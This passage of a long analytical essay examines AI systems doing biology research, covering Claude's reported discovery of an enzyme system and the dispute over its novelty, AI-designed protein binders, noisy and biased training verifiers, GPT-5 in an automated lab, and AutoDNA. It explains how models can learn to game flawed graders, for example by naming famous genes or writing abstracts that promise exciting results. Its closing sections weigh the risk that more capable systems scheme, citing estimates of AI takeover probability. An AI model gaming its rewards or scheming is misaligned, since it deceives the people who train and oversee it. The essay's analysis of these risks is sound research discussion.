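Counting the repeats doesn't show that they do anything, because errors in copying DNA can also produce repeats. The RNA measurements are better evidence that the array has a function. SMARTmania describes other researchers' data on SA1, a virus that infects staphylococcus bacteria. Fifteen minutes after infection, RNA from the array made up as much as 8% of all the RNA copied from the virus's DNA. A virus that makes so much of this RNA probably benefits from the array. Anthropic also couldn't have influenced the measurement, because it was published before the search.

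ART resembles CRISPR only to a limited extent. It lacks the nearby *cas* genes that supply CRISPR's cutting proteins, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. Anthropic defends the comparison by noting that only a handful of known systems share ART's combination of features, and that scientists can program all of them. That sample is small, and it may be biased because biologists put most work into systems that look useful.

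Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described ART on X as a molecular machine that "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". He told the UN Security Council the same day that the finding was preliminary. Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries CNN's reporting.

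Biologists outside the company were more reserved. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were very interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing or explain what the system does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the find "genuinely intriguing" and said it deserved more work. However, Anthropic showed Zhang the report before publication and released his comments itself, so they aren't equivalent to a journal-commissioned review. No journal had reviewed the work when Anthropic announced it.

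Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* says researchers must next find out whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses the RNAs and what the virus gains from the system. This could take a long time. Researchers reported CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but others didn't show how to program the system to cut chosen DNA until 2012. So far, Claude has done the identification, which LabBench results suggest models are better at, while people are choosing the experiments.

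### The Copenhagen group's claim

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that he had already found the same thing in research he had not yet published. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports him saying that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN that he had put drafts of his dissertation, analyses and descriptions of these systems into his private Claude account. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" and said the overlap went beyond two groups working on related proteins.

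Parts of ART had already been published. Diario TI cites a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described the reverse transcriptase in a virus called MarsHill and an adjacent non-coding region. Anthropic accepts that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports the company's narrower claim, that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the additional protein as parts of a larger system. If Mestre's unpublished work matches this finding, Claude would not have been the first to make it.

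Mestre offers two explanations. One is that information about his group's work somehow ended up in the model's training data. He says he cannot show that Anthropic took the work deliberately, and he is not claiming that it did. If his drafts were in the training data, the agent may have singled out the array because the model had already been trained on a description of it. The search would then be poor evidence of discovery, just as a memorised answer is poor evidence of mathematical skill.

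Yoon and colleagues rely on the session transcripts, which show an agent reading the DNA and recognising the repeats directly. The transcripts are good evidence that the agent didn't look the answer up, but they can't rule out that its training influenced it, since a model may react to something familiar without recording where it learned it. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first entered his work. If that model also picked out the array, his drafts weren't needed to find it.

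Mestre's other explanation, which he finds more plausible, is that more prior knowledge and human direction went into the search than Anthropic's description suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, raises a similar point. Peter Yoon, the lead author, used to work in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. By Finkelstein's count, four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and experts in the field.

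Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". That can be true and Mestre can still be partly right, because a short instruction can contain a lot of expertise. Choosing reverse transcriptases, out of all the enzymes in the database, and asking for unfamiliar partner genes pointed the agents to where specialists already expected to find new systems. The agents still had to notice the repeats. To measure how much the experts contributed, Anthropic could give the same agents to people who know little about these enzymes and see what the agents find.

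Or Claude and the Copenhagen group may have reached the same result independently. Finkelstein says this isn't unusual in science, and Amodei said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If Claude and the Copenhagen group did work independently, Mestre's claim weakens Anthropic's case that the finding was new but strengthens the case for Claude's judgement, because a specialist had also thought the system worth describing.

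Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the available evidence which explanation is right, but the dispute does show that novelty is hard to check. The agent searched the published literature, as a careful scientist would, but that search could not have found a draft dissertation. A biologist in the field might have heard about it from a colleague or at a conference.

Finkelstein expects many scientists will now hesitate to give these tools unpublished results. Sharing those results could also spoil tests such as LabBench, which require that models have had no access to a laboratory's private records.

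### Proteins designed to order

Claude's protein designs were less disputed, mostly because a laboratory can test them directly. The task was to design *binders*, proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. Many drugs, including antibody drugs, work by binding to a target. Anthropic chose 15 targets and gave Claude its instructions. Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, helped make and measure the designs. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, people did very little after the initial prompt.

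pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that 26.7% of the designs by Claude Mythos Preview worked, as did 22.6% of those by Claude Opus 4.8. Claude produced a working binder for 14 of the 15 targets, and in many cases improved on the results of design competitions for the same targets. The success rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%.

About three-quarters of the designs failed in the laboratory, but a batch can be useful even if most of its designs fail. If a quarter of the designs for a target work and each succeeds or fails independently, a batch of ten has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of containing at least one good binder. With a success rate of one in twenty, the chance is still 40%. Neither Claude nor its users need to know beforehand which designs will work, because laboratory tests can identify them. But a larger batch doesn't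 help with a target for which every design fails.

Adaptyv Bio runs an automated laboratory that accepts protein sequences from people and AI agents, which makes this sort of testing unusually cheap. The company sells this service, so it gains from publicity about AI-designed proteins. That commercial interest matters less here than it would in a judgement about whether an idea is interesting, because whether a protein binds to its target is a physical measurement that another laboratory can repeat.

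The comparison with human experts is harder to interpret. Anthropic chose mostly standard, well-studied targets so that it could compare Claude's results with published ones, but Claude may have read about successful binders for them. This is less of a concern for the two newer targets Anthropic added, 15-PGDH and GDF-8. People who entered the earlier competitions may also have had weaker design tools than Claude had. On the other hand, Anthropic expects that expert protein designers guiding Claude would do better than Claude did with little help.

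Binding is also only a proxy for benefit to patients. GDF-8 limits muscle growth, and a protein might bind to it without blocking it, or block it without helping a patient with muscle wasting. The binder project measured an early, cheap step in drug development, and CAST showed that a drug can do well on a proxy and still kill people.

### Don't human scientists need the same checks?

People who are impressed by these projects can fairly call this a double standard. If a doctoral student had spotted ART's repeats, other biologists would have asked for experiments before accepting that it was a gene editor, but they would still have called the student the discoverer. Students also often work on problems their supervisors chose. Human protein designers send their designs to a laboratory too, and many of those designs fail.

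The objection is right about what the checks show. Claude isn't a worse biologist than a person for needing a laboratory to confirm its ideas, because everyone in biology needs one. Gustavo Sudre, who works on AI and brain imaging at King's College London, told CNN that Claude had received a broad direction and then had to judge for itself what was interesting. He called this "a real shift" from asking a model to analyse a particular dataset. Anthropic isn't alone in reporting such work. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier AI systems that came up with drug candidates, gene-editing experiments and explanations of biological mechanisms, which researchers then confirmed in the laboratory.

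But a human biologist also does much of the checking. The student who spotted the repeats could plan the experiments, do them, notice when a result looked wrong and change the plan. Sudre says that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge, and with ART, people are doing that work. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London thinks that robots are still far from handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Even if robots could do these tasks, somebody or something would have to decide which ones to do.

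The number of proposals also matters. A student who finds one strange system in a year can spend the next few years studying it, but Claude's agents produced 20 candidates in less than a day. If a scientist needed three months to learn whether each was worth pursuing, checking them all would take five years. Finkelstein says AI systems are good at quickly pursuing a very large number of unproductive paths, which is an advantage only while the dead ends are easy to recognise. An agent can often recognise them by itself in a DNA sequence, but ruling one out in a laboratory takes somebody's time.

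When checking is this expensive, the system's ability to rank its own proposals becomes important. ART is one of the 20 candidates that Claude's agents ranked highest. A fair assessment of their judgement would also cover the other 19 and a sample of the thousands they rejected, which may include better systems. It would also cover searches that found nothing, which companies have little reason to announce. The binder project comes closer because it reports a success rate for all of its targets, including the one where Claude failed.

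Both projects also suited a general model. A repeated sequence is visible in the text of the DNA, and a test for binding gives a clear result for each design. The idea that a faulty gene causes a disease by killing one type of cell can't be read from the DNA in this way, and no test of it gives such a clear result. If Claude suggested 20 such genes, scientists would have to decide which to test first, and Claude's skill at finding repeats wouldn't be enough reason to rely on its ranking.

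## Can a usable training signal for biology be built?

An AI system might learn to rank 20 candidate genes well if developers could score its rankings during training. The scores could come from expert rubrics, the scientific literature, computer models of cells or laboratory experiments. Each of these sources contains errors. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the feedback available in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy. Developers may still be able to train on it, depending on how common the errors are and whether they follow a pattern.

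### How much error can training bear?

Suppose a verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong answer with probability f, and gives a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts. A right answer then earns t on average and a wrong one earns f, so

expected reward gap = t − f.

A perfect verifier has a gap of 1. A verifier that rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones has t = 0.7 and f = 0.3, so its gap is 0.4. Training still pushes the model towards right answers, but more weakly. By the usual rule for averaging, a developer would need about six times as many attempts (1/0.4²) to get as clear a signal as a perfect verifier gives. If both error rates are 50%, the gap is zero and the verifier is no better than a coin toss.

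The gap can be large even when most of the rewarded answers are wrong. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 proposed disease genes are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right proposals (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). It accepts 9 right proposals and 99 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the rewarded proposals are right. But a right proposal is nine times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. If the mistaken rewards fall at random, they don't push the model in any particular direction.

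Mistakes that follow a pattern do more harm. Suppose the same verifier accepts 95% of the wrong proposals that name a famous cancer gene. These wrong proposals now get a higher reward, on average, than right ones, so the gap is −0.05 and the model learns to name famous cancer genes more often as training continues. If the model rarely names such genes at first, these mistakes hardly affect the verifier's overall error rate, so the developer may not anticipate the problem.

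Software has a similar problem. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that software project maintainers would reject some code that passes the automatic tests. The tests check whether code works, but maintainers also have to read it and fit it into the rest of the project. If two programs pass and maintainers would accept only one, t and f are both 1 and the gap is zero, so training on the tests alone doesn't favour the program maintainers want.

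*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) measured the effect of random mistakes by training Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests, and deliberately reversing some test results. In the main runs, each group of attempts had probability p of having all its results reversed. This reverses every attempt's weight in that group, so the average update to the model is 1 − 2p times its normal size. The formula above gives the same factor when t = 1 − p and f = p.

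Training with correct results raised the model's score on 90 other problems from 48.7% to 89.0%, where 100% means passing every test. The score stayed within 1 percentage point of 89.0% when up to 20% of the groups had reversed results, was 2 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. The title claims more than the data support, since the 95% confidence interval with 20% reversed runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

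How the errors were distributed also seemed to matter. When the team reversed individual test results independently, each with a 10% probability, the model's best score was 85.4%, compared with 89.1% when the team reversed whole groups of results at the same rate. The comparison rests on few runs, but if it holds up, it is a problem for training on laboratory results, where much of the noise affects each sample separately.

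Plesner and his colleagues also ran a small test on science. They trained the model on 250 GPQA questions and tested it on the 198 in the hardest set. Its best score rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with correct rewards, to 60.4% with 5% error and to 60.3% with 30% error. They ran each setting only once, and scores on this test are uncertain by several points, so errors in the rewards might have removed much of the gain without showing up in these scores.

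The team drew new random mistakes each time the model was given a problem, so none of these controlled runs included a lasting blind spot like the one about cancer genes. The results are therefore more encouraging about a noisy laboratory test than about a biased grader.

### Grading by rubric

In rubric-based training, a judge model scores each attempt against the experts' criteria, and the score becomes the reward. An answer about the disease gene might earn two points for explaining how the fault kills the cell and three for proposing an experiment that could disprove the idea. The judge's scores are more likely to match an expert's on narrow questions like these than on whether the whole proposal is good.

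The judge's ability matters a great deal. In another part of their experiment, Plesner and colleagues had a second model, the judge, predict whether the code would pass each test instead of running the tests, which they compare to marking an answer against a rubric. The trained model's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0% with real tests. The two judges differed in both how often they were wrong and what they got wrong, and the team trained only one model with each, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

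Rubrics also take a lot of expert time. LifeSciBench needed 173 scientists to write 750 tasks, while reinforcement learning can use hundreds of thousands of tasks. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to save that time by training one model both to answer science questions and to write the checks for its answers. A check might be to work backwards from the result, or to make sure that a quantity can't be negative. A separate judge model applies every check to every answer.

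The first stage uses questions with known answers, which make up between 1% and 10% of the total. A check that passes all the right answers gets a higher reward for each wrong answer it rejects. For example, if the model writes eight answers, three of them right, a check that passes those three and rejects four of the five wrong ones gets a reward of 4/5. A check that passes all eight gets zero, and a check that rejects even one right answer gets a negative reward.

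In the second stage there is no answer key, and an answer's reward is the share of checks it passes. The program then scores the checks by treating answers that pass more than about 80% of them as correct. The same model writes the answers and the checks, so it can make the same mistake in both. If it doesn't know that a certain cell line is unreliable, none of its checks will catch an answer that relies on that cell line. He and colleagues recognise this risk and reward the model for writing varied checks, but variety helps only if the model knows enough to write a check that would catch the mistake.

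Even a rubric written by experts rewards only what they thought to include. A model can learn to mention a control experiment, admit uncertainty and cite evidence against its own idea, and still propose the wrong gene. Researchers who automate experiments therefore combine rubrics with stricter checks. Jiang (2026) describes ProtoPilot, a system that turns a biologist's aim into laboratory instructions. Its test set has 294 tasks based on 98 trusted protocols. The evaluation combines expert rubrics, checks that the equipment can carry out the instructions, and real experiments. A developer could use the rubric to discard poor attempts before running experiments on the rest.

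### Signals from the literature

Biologists have published millions of papers, which contain both answers to questions and evidence of what other scientists found useful. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use citations as that evidence in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. They then trained a model to pick the more cited paper from the two titles and abstracts. Training raised the accuracy of their 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The model also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the period covered by its training data.

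Tong's team then used this judge to train a second model that proposes follow-up research. For each paper, the second model writes several ideas, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of the others that it beats, so one that beats three of the four others earns 0.75. This avoids scoring each idea on its own, which is harder than choosing the better of two.

Citations measure how much attention other scientists gave a paper, which depends on fashion as well as merit. The judge also learned from abstracts of finished work, which include results that a proposal doesn't have yet. A model could earn a high reward by writing an abstract that promises an exciting result on a popular subject. Tong and colleagues report that their trained model's ideas received better judgements than the comparison models' ideas, but such judgements are not evidence that the research would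 work. Their dataset is also mainly about sciences other than biology. It has categories for computer science, mathematics and physics, and puts everything else under "others", where their best judge scored lowest (77.4%).

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the answers in existing material instead. This helps when a program can't easily tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The training program then replaces that answer with the reference answer and measures the probability the model assigns to each word of it. The reward is the average of these probabilities, minus the average without reasoning. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely therefore earns a reward, even if the model worded its own answer differently.

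They average the probabilities because multiplying them makes the reward too sensitive to a single unexpected word. If a three-word answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063 and the average is 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the average only to 0.55.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics without a rule-based verifier. Its average score on four general reasoning tests rose from 44.9% to 56.1%, compared with 54.7% when they used one. Its GPQA score rose from 32.4% to 37.6%. This suggests that developers can train on many science questions without building a verifier for each kind of answer.

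However, the method still needs a reference answer, which doesn't exist for a new disease gene. If the literature is wrong, the method rewards answers that repeat the mistake. It would suit textbook knowledge and settled findings better than the metformin variant, on which published studies disagree.

A developer could get more out of each paper by hiding its results and asking the model to predict them. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, tests a similar idea on physics and mathematics papers. A model reads the text up to the middle of an equation and writes a forecast of the rest. A second model then scores how much the forecast helps it predict the true ending:

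score = (log-probability of the ending with the forecast − log-probability without it) ÷ length of the ending.

Ranard limits the penalty for any one very improbable symbol, so that it can't cancel out an otherwise good forecast. The model might also raise the score without predicting anything, by writing text that familiarizes the scorer with the style of the papers. To test for this shortcut, Ranard first trained the scorer on similar papers, which left less to gain from familiarity with their style. On 1,363 equations, forecasts from GPT-5.5 still helped, while those from the smaller GPT-5.4 nano no longer did. Part of the small model's apparent skill may therefore have come from the shortcut. Ranard didn't train a model on this score, and training would be much more likely to find such shortcuts.

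Another problem is that scientists publish successful biology experiments more often than failures, so a model trained to predict published results could learn to predict that most hypotheses are true.

### Simulated cells

If a computer model could predict how a cell responds to a treatment, an AI system could practise on simulated cells and get results within seconds. The stronger judge in the experiment by Plesner and colleagues came close to replacing real tests of code in this way. Cells are harder because nobody can list everything that affects a cell, whereas a judge can read all of a short program. Researchers also disagree about whether elaborate models predict cell responses better than simple averages.

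The formula for the reward gap gives an idea of how good a simulator would have to be. Suppose its predictions and the true outcomes are jointly normal with correlation r, and the verifier accepts every treatment that the simulator rates above average. If a "right" treatment is one that really is above average, a standard result gives

t = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, f = 1 − t, and a gap of (2/π) × arcsin(r).

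| Correlation r | Right treatments accepted (t) | Wrong treatments accepted (f) | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 44% | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 20% | 0.59 |

If the mistakes were random, a simulator with a correlation of 0.5 would be slightly worse than the verifier with 30% error, which did little harm in the programming experiment. A simulator with a correlation of 0.2 would be in the range of error rates where training deteriorated badly.

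But a simulator usually gives the same wrong answer each time it tests the same treatment, so repeating the test doesn't help. As with any proxy, training would also push a model toward the treatments that the simulator overrates most. A developer could limit the damage by regularly testing some of the top-rated treatments on real cells and correcting the simulator with the results. This would use far fewer experiments than scoring every attempt in a laboratory, but the simulator could still improve only as fast as the laboratory produced results.

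Developers can also skip the simulator and score predictions against existing laboratory measurements, as *PertMind* did with gene perturbations. The score is then as reliable as the measurements, but the AI system can train only on experiments that someone has already run.

### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds automated laboratories, began testing whether GPT-5 could improve a biological process by doing experiments. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that designing the best experiment is "a hard-hard problem", because a good design is hard both to produce and to verify. The companies therefore chose a task whose result a machine could measure quickly.

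The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the lysate, the fluid that contains the protein-making machinery. They add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and a source of energy. The test protein glows green, so its brightness shows how much the mixture has made. GPT-5 had to find the recipe with the lowest cost per gram of protein.

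In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments. In each round, GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes in four wells each, and the remaining wells held standards and controls. A program checked that Ginkgo's robots could carry out each design. The robots then mixed the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes interpreting them and designed the next plates.

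| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no earlier results; staff changed some ingredients to reduce noise |
| 2 | 32 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Extra ingredients, many of them suggested by GPT-5 |
| 4 | 48 | Improved DNA and lysate, internet access, analysis tools, a rival team's paper and more detailed data |
| 5 | 62 | Further results |
| 6 | 128 | A rubric for selecting designs |

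The best recipe made 27% more protein per litre than the best published recipe, from Michael Jewett's laboratory, and cut the cost by 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates in the six rounds. They all work or used to work for the two companies, and Michigan Public (2026) reported in June that their paper had not been peer reviewed.

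GPT-5 made some good decisions without help. Before the team gave it Jewett's paper, it suggested replacing some expensive building blocks of RNA with cheaper ones, which was central to Jewett's own savings. Only two of the 480 plates had basic flaws. On one, GPT-5 had included so many ingredients that the wells held too much liquid. On the other, an error in converting units left only two sugars in the recipes.

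People still did much of the work. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that people chose the problem, the measure of success and the limits on the experiments GPT-5 could design. Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' instructions, made the lysate and loaded the machines. After GPT-5 noted that repeats of the same recipe could vary by more than 40%, staff changed the stock solutions and reduced the typical variation to 17%. With four repeats of each recipe, the error in the average is half that, about 8.5%, which is a much better signal than most experiments in cells provide.

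The largest improvement came in round 4, when the team gave GPT-5 Jewett's paper, internet access and data-analysis tools, and Ginkgo's staff supplied better DNA and lysate. Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell from the results how much each contributed. Buntz reports that Jewett told *Nature* the winning recipe is "broadly similar" to his own.

The published costs allow a rough breakdown of the saving. Jewett's mixture cost $1,676 per litre and the new one costs about $1,283, or 23% less. Because the new mixture also makes 27% more protein, it is 40% cheaper per gram. Only about $65 of the $393 saved on each litre came from the salts, sugars and other ingredients that GPT-5 varied. The rest came from using less lysate and DNA, which the standard procedure set at the same reduced amounts in every well. GPT-5 still had to find a recipe that made more protein with less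 lysate, but a better lysate made this easier.

To separate these contributions, the companies could run the same number of experiments with the same materials and have a standard optimisation program choose the recipes, or have GPT-5 choose them without Jewett's paper. Other groups had already used machine learning on this problem, so a program without a language model might also have done well with 29,000 tries.

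In the experiment's first three rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs before the team selected which to run. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs continued to fall in rounds 4 and 5, when the team selected designs at random. This wasn't a controlled test, but it gives no reason to think the model's scores could have replaced laboratory results.

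Even this clear measurement was a proxy. The robots screened recipes in tiny wells, but the $422 figure comes from larger, hand-prepared tubes, where the mixture probably gets more oxygen. Of the six top recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the cheapest in tubes made the least protein in the wells. These six had already done well in screening, so they don't show how closely the two measurements agree in general. When the team used another of these recipes to make 12 other proteins, it could see only six of the proteins with a standard laboratory method. A recipe that is excellent for the glowing protein may need more work for a protein that a drug company wants.

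### Six rounds and one problem

Smith and colleagues write that their laboratory can produce enough data for reinforcement learning, but they don't describe any such training in this project. GPT-5 simply read the earlier results before designing the next plates.

DeepSeek's main training run used more than five million scored attempts, about 180 times the number of recipes in the six rounds of the Ginkgo experiment. Smaller runs need fewer, but Yu and colleagues scored eight answers to each of 768 questions before every set of updates, so five sets of updates required more attempts than the whole experiment. Laboratories can narrow this gap by buying more robots.

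The number of rounds is a harder problem, since they have to run one after another. DeepSeek's run had 10,400 rounds. The laboratory completed six in six months, and the 20-hour wait for the protein would limit it to about one a day. Developers could get more out of each round by updating the model several times on the same results, but eventually the model would be learning from attempts that its current version wouldn't make.

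DeepSeek's model practised on 32 questions in every step, while all 29,527 of the GPT-5 answers that the laboratory tested were also to a single question. A model trained on the laboratory's results might become excellent at mixing ingredients for cell-free synthesis and learn nothing about which gene causes a disease. To teach biology more widely, developers would need hundreds or thousands of different laboratory tasks, and for each one somebody would have to choose a measurement, prepare the materials and control the noise, as Ginkgo's staff did here.

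### AutoDNA

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have automated some of this preparation for experiments with DNA (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*). Their system, AutoDNA, uses several language-model agents to search the literature, plan procedures, track supplies and write the code that controls the instruments. It represents each instrument as a few simple commands described in ordinary language. A machine that heats samples, for example, has one command to set the temperature and another to start. The coding agent could produce only a vague outline without these commands, but with them it wrote working code for a test that detects DNA and fixed an omission that would have left the instruments measuring empty wells.

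In one experiment, AutoDNA improved a method for building DNA one letter at a time. It tried different washing solutions, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. Over four rounds, the share of strands that gained the right letter at each step rose from 93.0% to 98.0%. A fifth round, meant to save time, lowered the share slightly, so AutoDNA stopped.

Raising the success rate of each step from 93% to 98% greatly increases the share of correct strands. If each step succeeds independently, about 13% of strands 100 letters long would be correct at 98%, compared with only 0.07% at 93% (0.93¹⁰⁰). AutoDNA also cut the time for this search from almost 24 hours to less than seven by running similar procedures side by side. Feedback within hours is slow compared with a mathematics verifier, but much faster than in most of biology.

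AutoDNA's most complex task was to store computer data in DNA and read it back. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that in the version published in *Nature* in November 2026, the system carried out 11,382 instrument operations and recovered the data without error. People still had to refill supplies and maintain the machines. A computer can score this result exactly because the researchers know what data they stored.

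So parts of laboratory biology can be measurable tasks, and AI systems are beginning to create the conditions for practising them. But AutoDNA and the Ginkgo experiment both started with a goal that an instrument could measure. In the disease gene example, more robots could count dying cells more precisely, but that wouldn't show whether the result holds in patients.

Automated laboratories can also misinterpret results. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes A-Lab, a materials laboratory whose developers reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later received a correction. If a laboratory rewarded an AI system for each material that its software classified as new, the system would learn to make materials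 that the software wrongly classified as new.

### Do better attempts make grading easier?

One hopeful argument is that much of the evaluation problem will go away as models improve, because tasks look impossible to grade only while the attempts are poor. For example, successive AI models might try to reproduce the same published experiment. The first chooses a suitable method but uses the wrong cells and never finishes the analysis. Graders may disagree about how much credit this deserves, because they have to decide what each part is worth. A later model completes the experiment and gets the same result as the original scientists, so graders have little to disagree about.

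The early stages of the Ginkgo experiment fit this description fairly well. Jiao recalls that she didn't know whether GPT-5 could design a single working experiment, and that both teams were surprised when its designs produced any protein at all. Once the recipes worked, ranking them was simple. Success is also easy to recognize in AutoDNA's storage task, because the data either come back intact or don't.

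However, both tasks had clear criteria for success from the start. Reproducing a published result does too, but much of biology doesn't. If a model proposes a new cause of a disease, there is no original result to compare it with. Better proposals may even be harder to grade, because a biologist can reject a confused idea in a minute but may need months of experiments to decide between two sensible ones. A rubric may also credit only one of several reasonable choices, as in LabBench. The argument therefore works only for tasks where people can recognise success when they see it.

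Developers need a training signal most when a model's attempts are still poor, so they can't wait for better models to make grading easy. They can start by giving partial credit. Suppose a task has six steps, and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task in about 5% of attempts (0.6⁶). If developers reward only complete success and sample eight attempts at a time, all eight will fail 68% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them. If they give a point for each correct step, scores will almost always vary within the group, and the model can learn from the better attempts.

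Many of the signals above already give partial credit. A recipe that makes a little protein scores higher than one that makes none. Plesner and colleagues gave a third of a point to a program that passed one of three tests, and Yu and colleagues found that their probability reward gives reasonable scores to partly correct answers.

But partial credit works only if the steps lead towards the goal. In the disease example, a developer could give points for choosing a gene that is active in the right cells, using a proper control and analysing the data correctly. A model could earn all these points with a gene that has nothing to do with the disease. Because these steps are easy to score, the model would improve at them first, and its average reward would rise while its choice of gene got no better. The developer could award these points only when the gene was right, but would then need to know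 which gene was right.

This limits partial credit to problems whose answers somebody already knows or can soon measure, but it could still be useful there. A developer could take genes whose role in a disease is well established, hide the papers that established it and reward a model for each step towards the known answer. The model would have to be trained only on data from before those papers, or it might remember them. The habits it learned from solved diseases also might not work on unsolved ones. Applying them there would be a form of transfer too, although between much more similar tasks than mathematics and biology.

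## Would the transfer route need more powerful systems, and would they be more dangerous?

Developers who rely on transfer can put off the problem of judging work in biology, but Carlsmith warned that this route might need a much more powerful system, which might be more likely to scheme. His warning depends on three claims: that transfer to biology requires more general capability than direct training would, that scheming becomes a serious risk by that level of capability, and that good evaluation would have automated biology before then. If any of these is false, his argument doesn't show that transfer is clearly the more dangerous route.

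### Three thresholds

Suppose a single scale measures how capable AI systems are in general. Let E be the level at which a system can do a biologist's thinking if developers train it on good evaluations of biology. T is the level at which it can do the same work if they train it only on measurable tasks. S is the level at which scheming becomes a serious risk.

| Order, lowest first | Which route is more dangerous? |
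|---|---|
| E, T, S or T, E, S | Neither, because both automate biology before scheming is a serious risk |
| E, S, T | Transfer |
| T, S, E | Evaluation |
| S, E, T | Both need systems that might scheme, but transfer needs a stronger one |
| S, T, E | Both need systems that might scheme, but evaluation needs a stronger one |

Carlsmith's warning describes the order E, S, T. The orders in which T comes before E are less plausible, because a developer with good evaluations of biology can also train on mathematics, and so shouldn't need a stronger system than a developer without them. T could still come before E if developers need very capable AI to build the evaluations, for example to simulate cells accurately.

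E and T are unknown because nobody has automated biology by either route, and there are only forecasts for S. The risk also probably rises gradually. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made rough guesses about the risk if a company took no special precautions against hidden misalignment. For AI systems that make AI research three times faster, he guessed that the risk would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. His guess was 5% for systems that make research ten times faster, and 25% for systems just able to replace human AI researchers.

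If the evaluation route could automate biology at the lowest of these levels and the transfer route only at the middle one, the transfer route would carry 20 times the risk. If both routes needed a system that could replace AI researchers, the transfer route could be at most four times as risky, because the risk at that level is already 25% and can't exceed 100%. Greenblatt's numbers come from his judgement, not from data, and he calls them very uncertain. By his estimates, the gap between E and T matters most if it falls where the risk is rising quickly.

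### Does transfer need a stronger system?

The evidence so far suggests that T is above the level of current systems. In the experiments on small models, training on mathematics either barely improved performance in medicine or made it worse. GPT-6 Astra is far weaker at designing experiments than at mathematics, even though OpenAI probably trained it on some biology too.

The same evidence is consistent with transfer never producing an AI system that is good at biology. Developers might then keep building more powerful systems, and taking on more risk, in the hope that the next one would be good enough, even though none of them would be.

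There is less evidence about how far below T a developer could get with good evaluation. On LifeSciBench, the specialised model GPT-Rosalind was about two releases ahead of OpenAI's general models. If the gap between E and T is about the same, the transfer route would need only a somewhat stronger system. But the gap might be much wider for work that nobody yet knows how to score.

The extra danger also depends on what companies would do otherwise. They already train stronger general systems to write code and do AI research. If a company would build a system at level T anyway, using it for biology adds only the danger of that use. Carlsmith's argument is strongest where a company, or a government regulating it, could stop at level E and still get the biology research it wanted.

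### Why a stronger system might scheme

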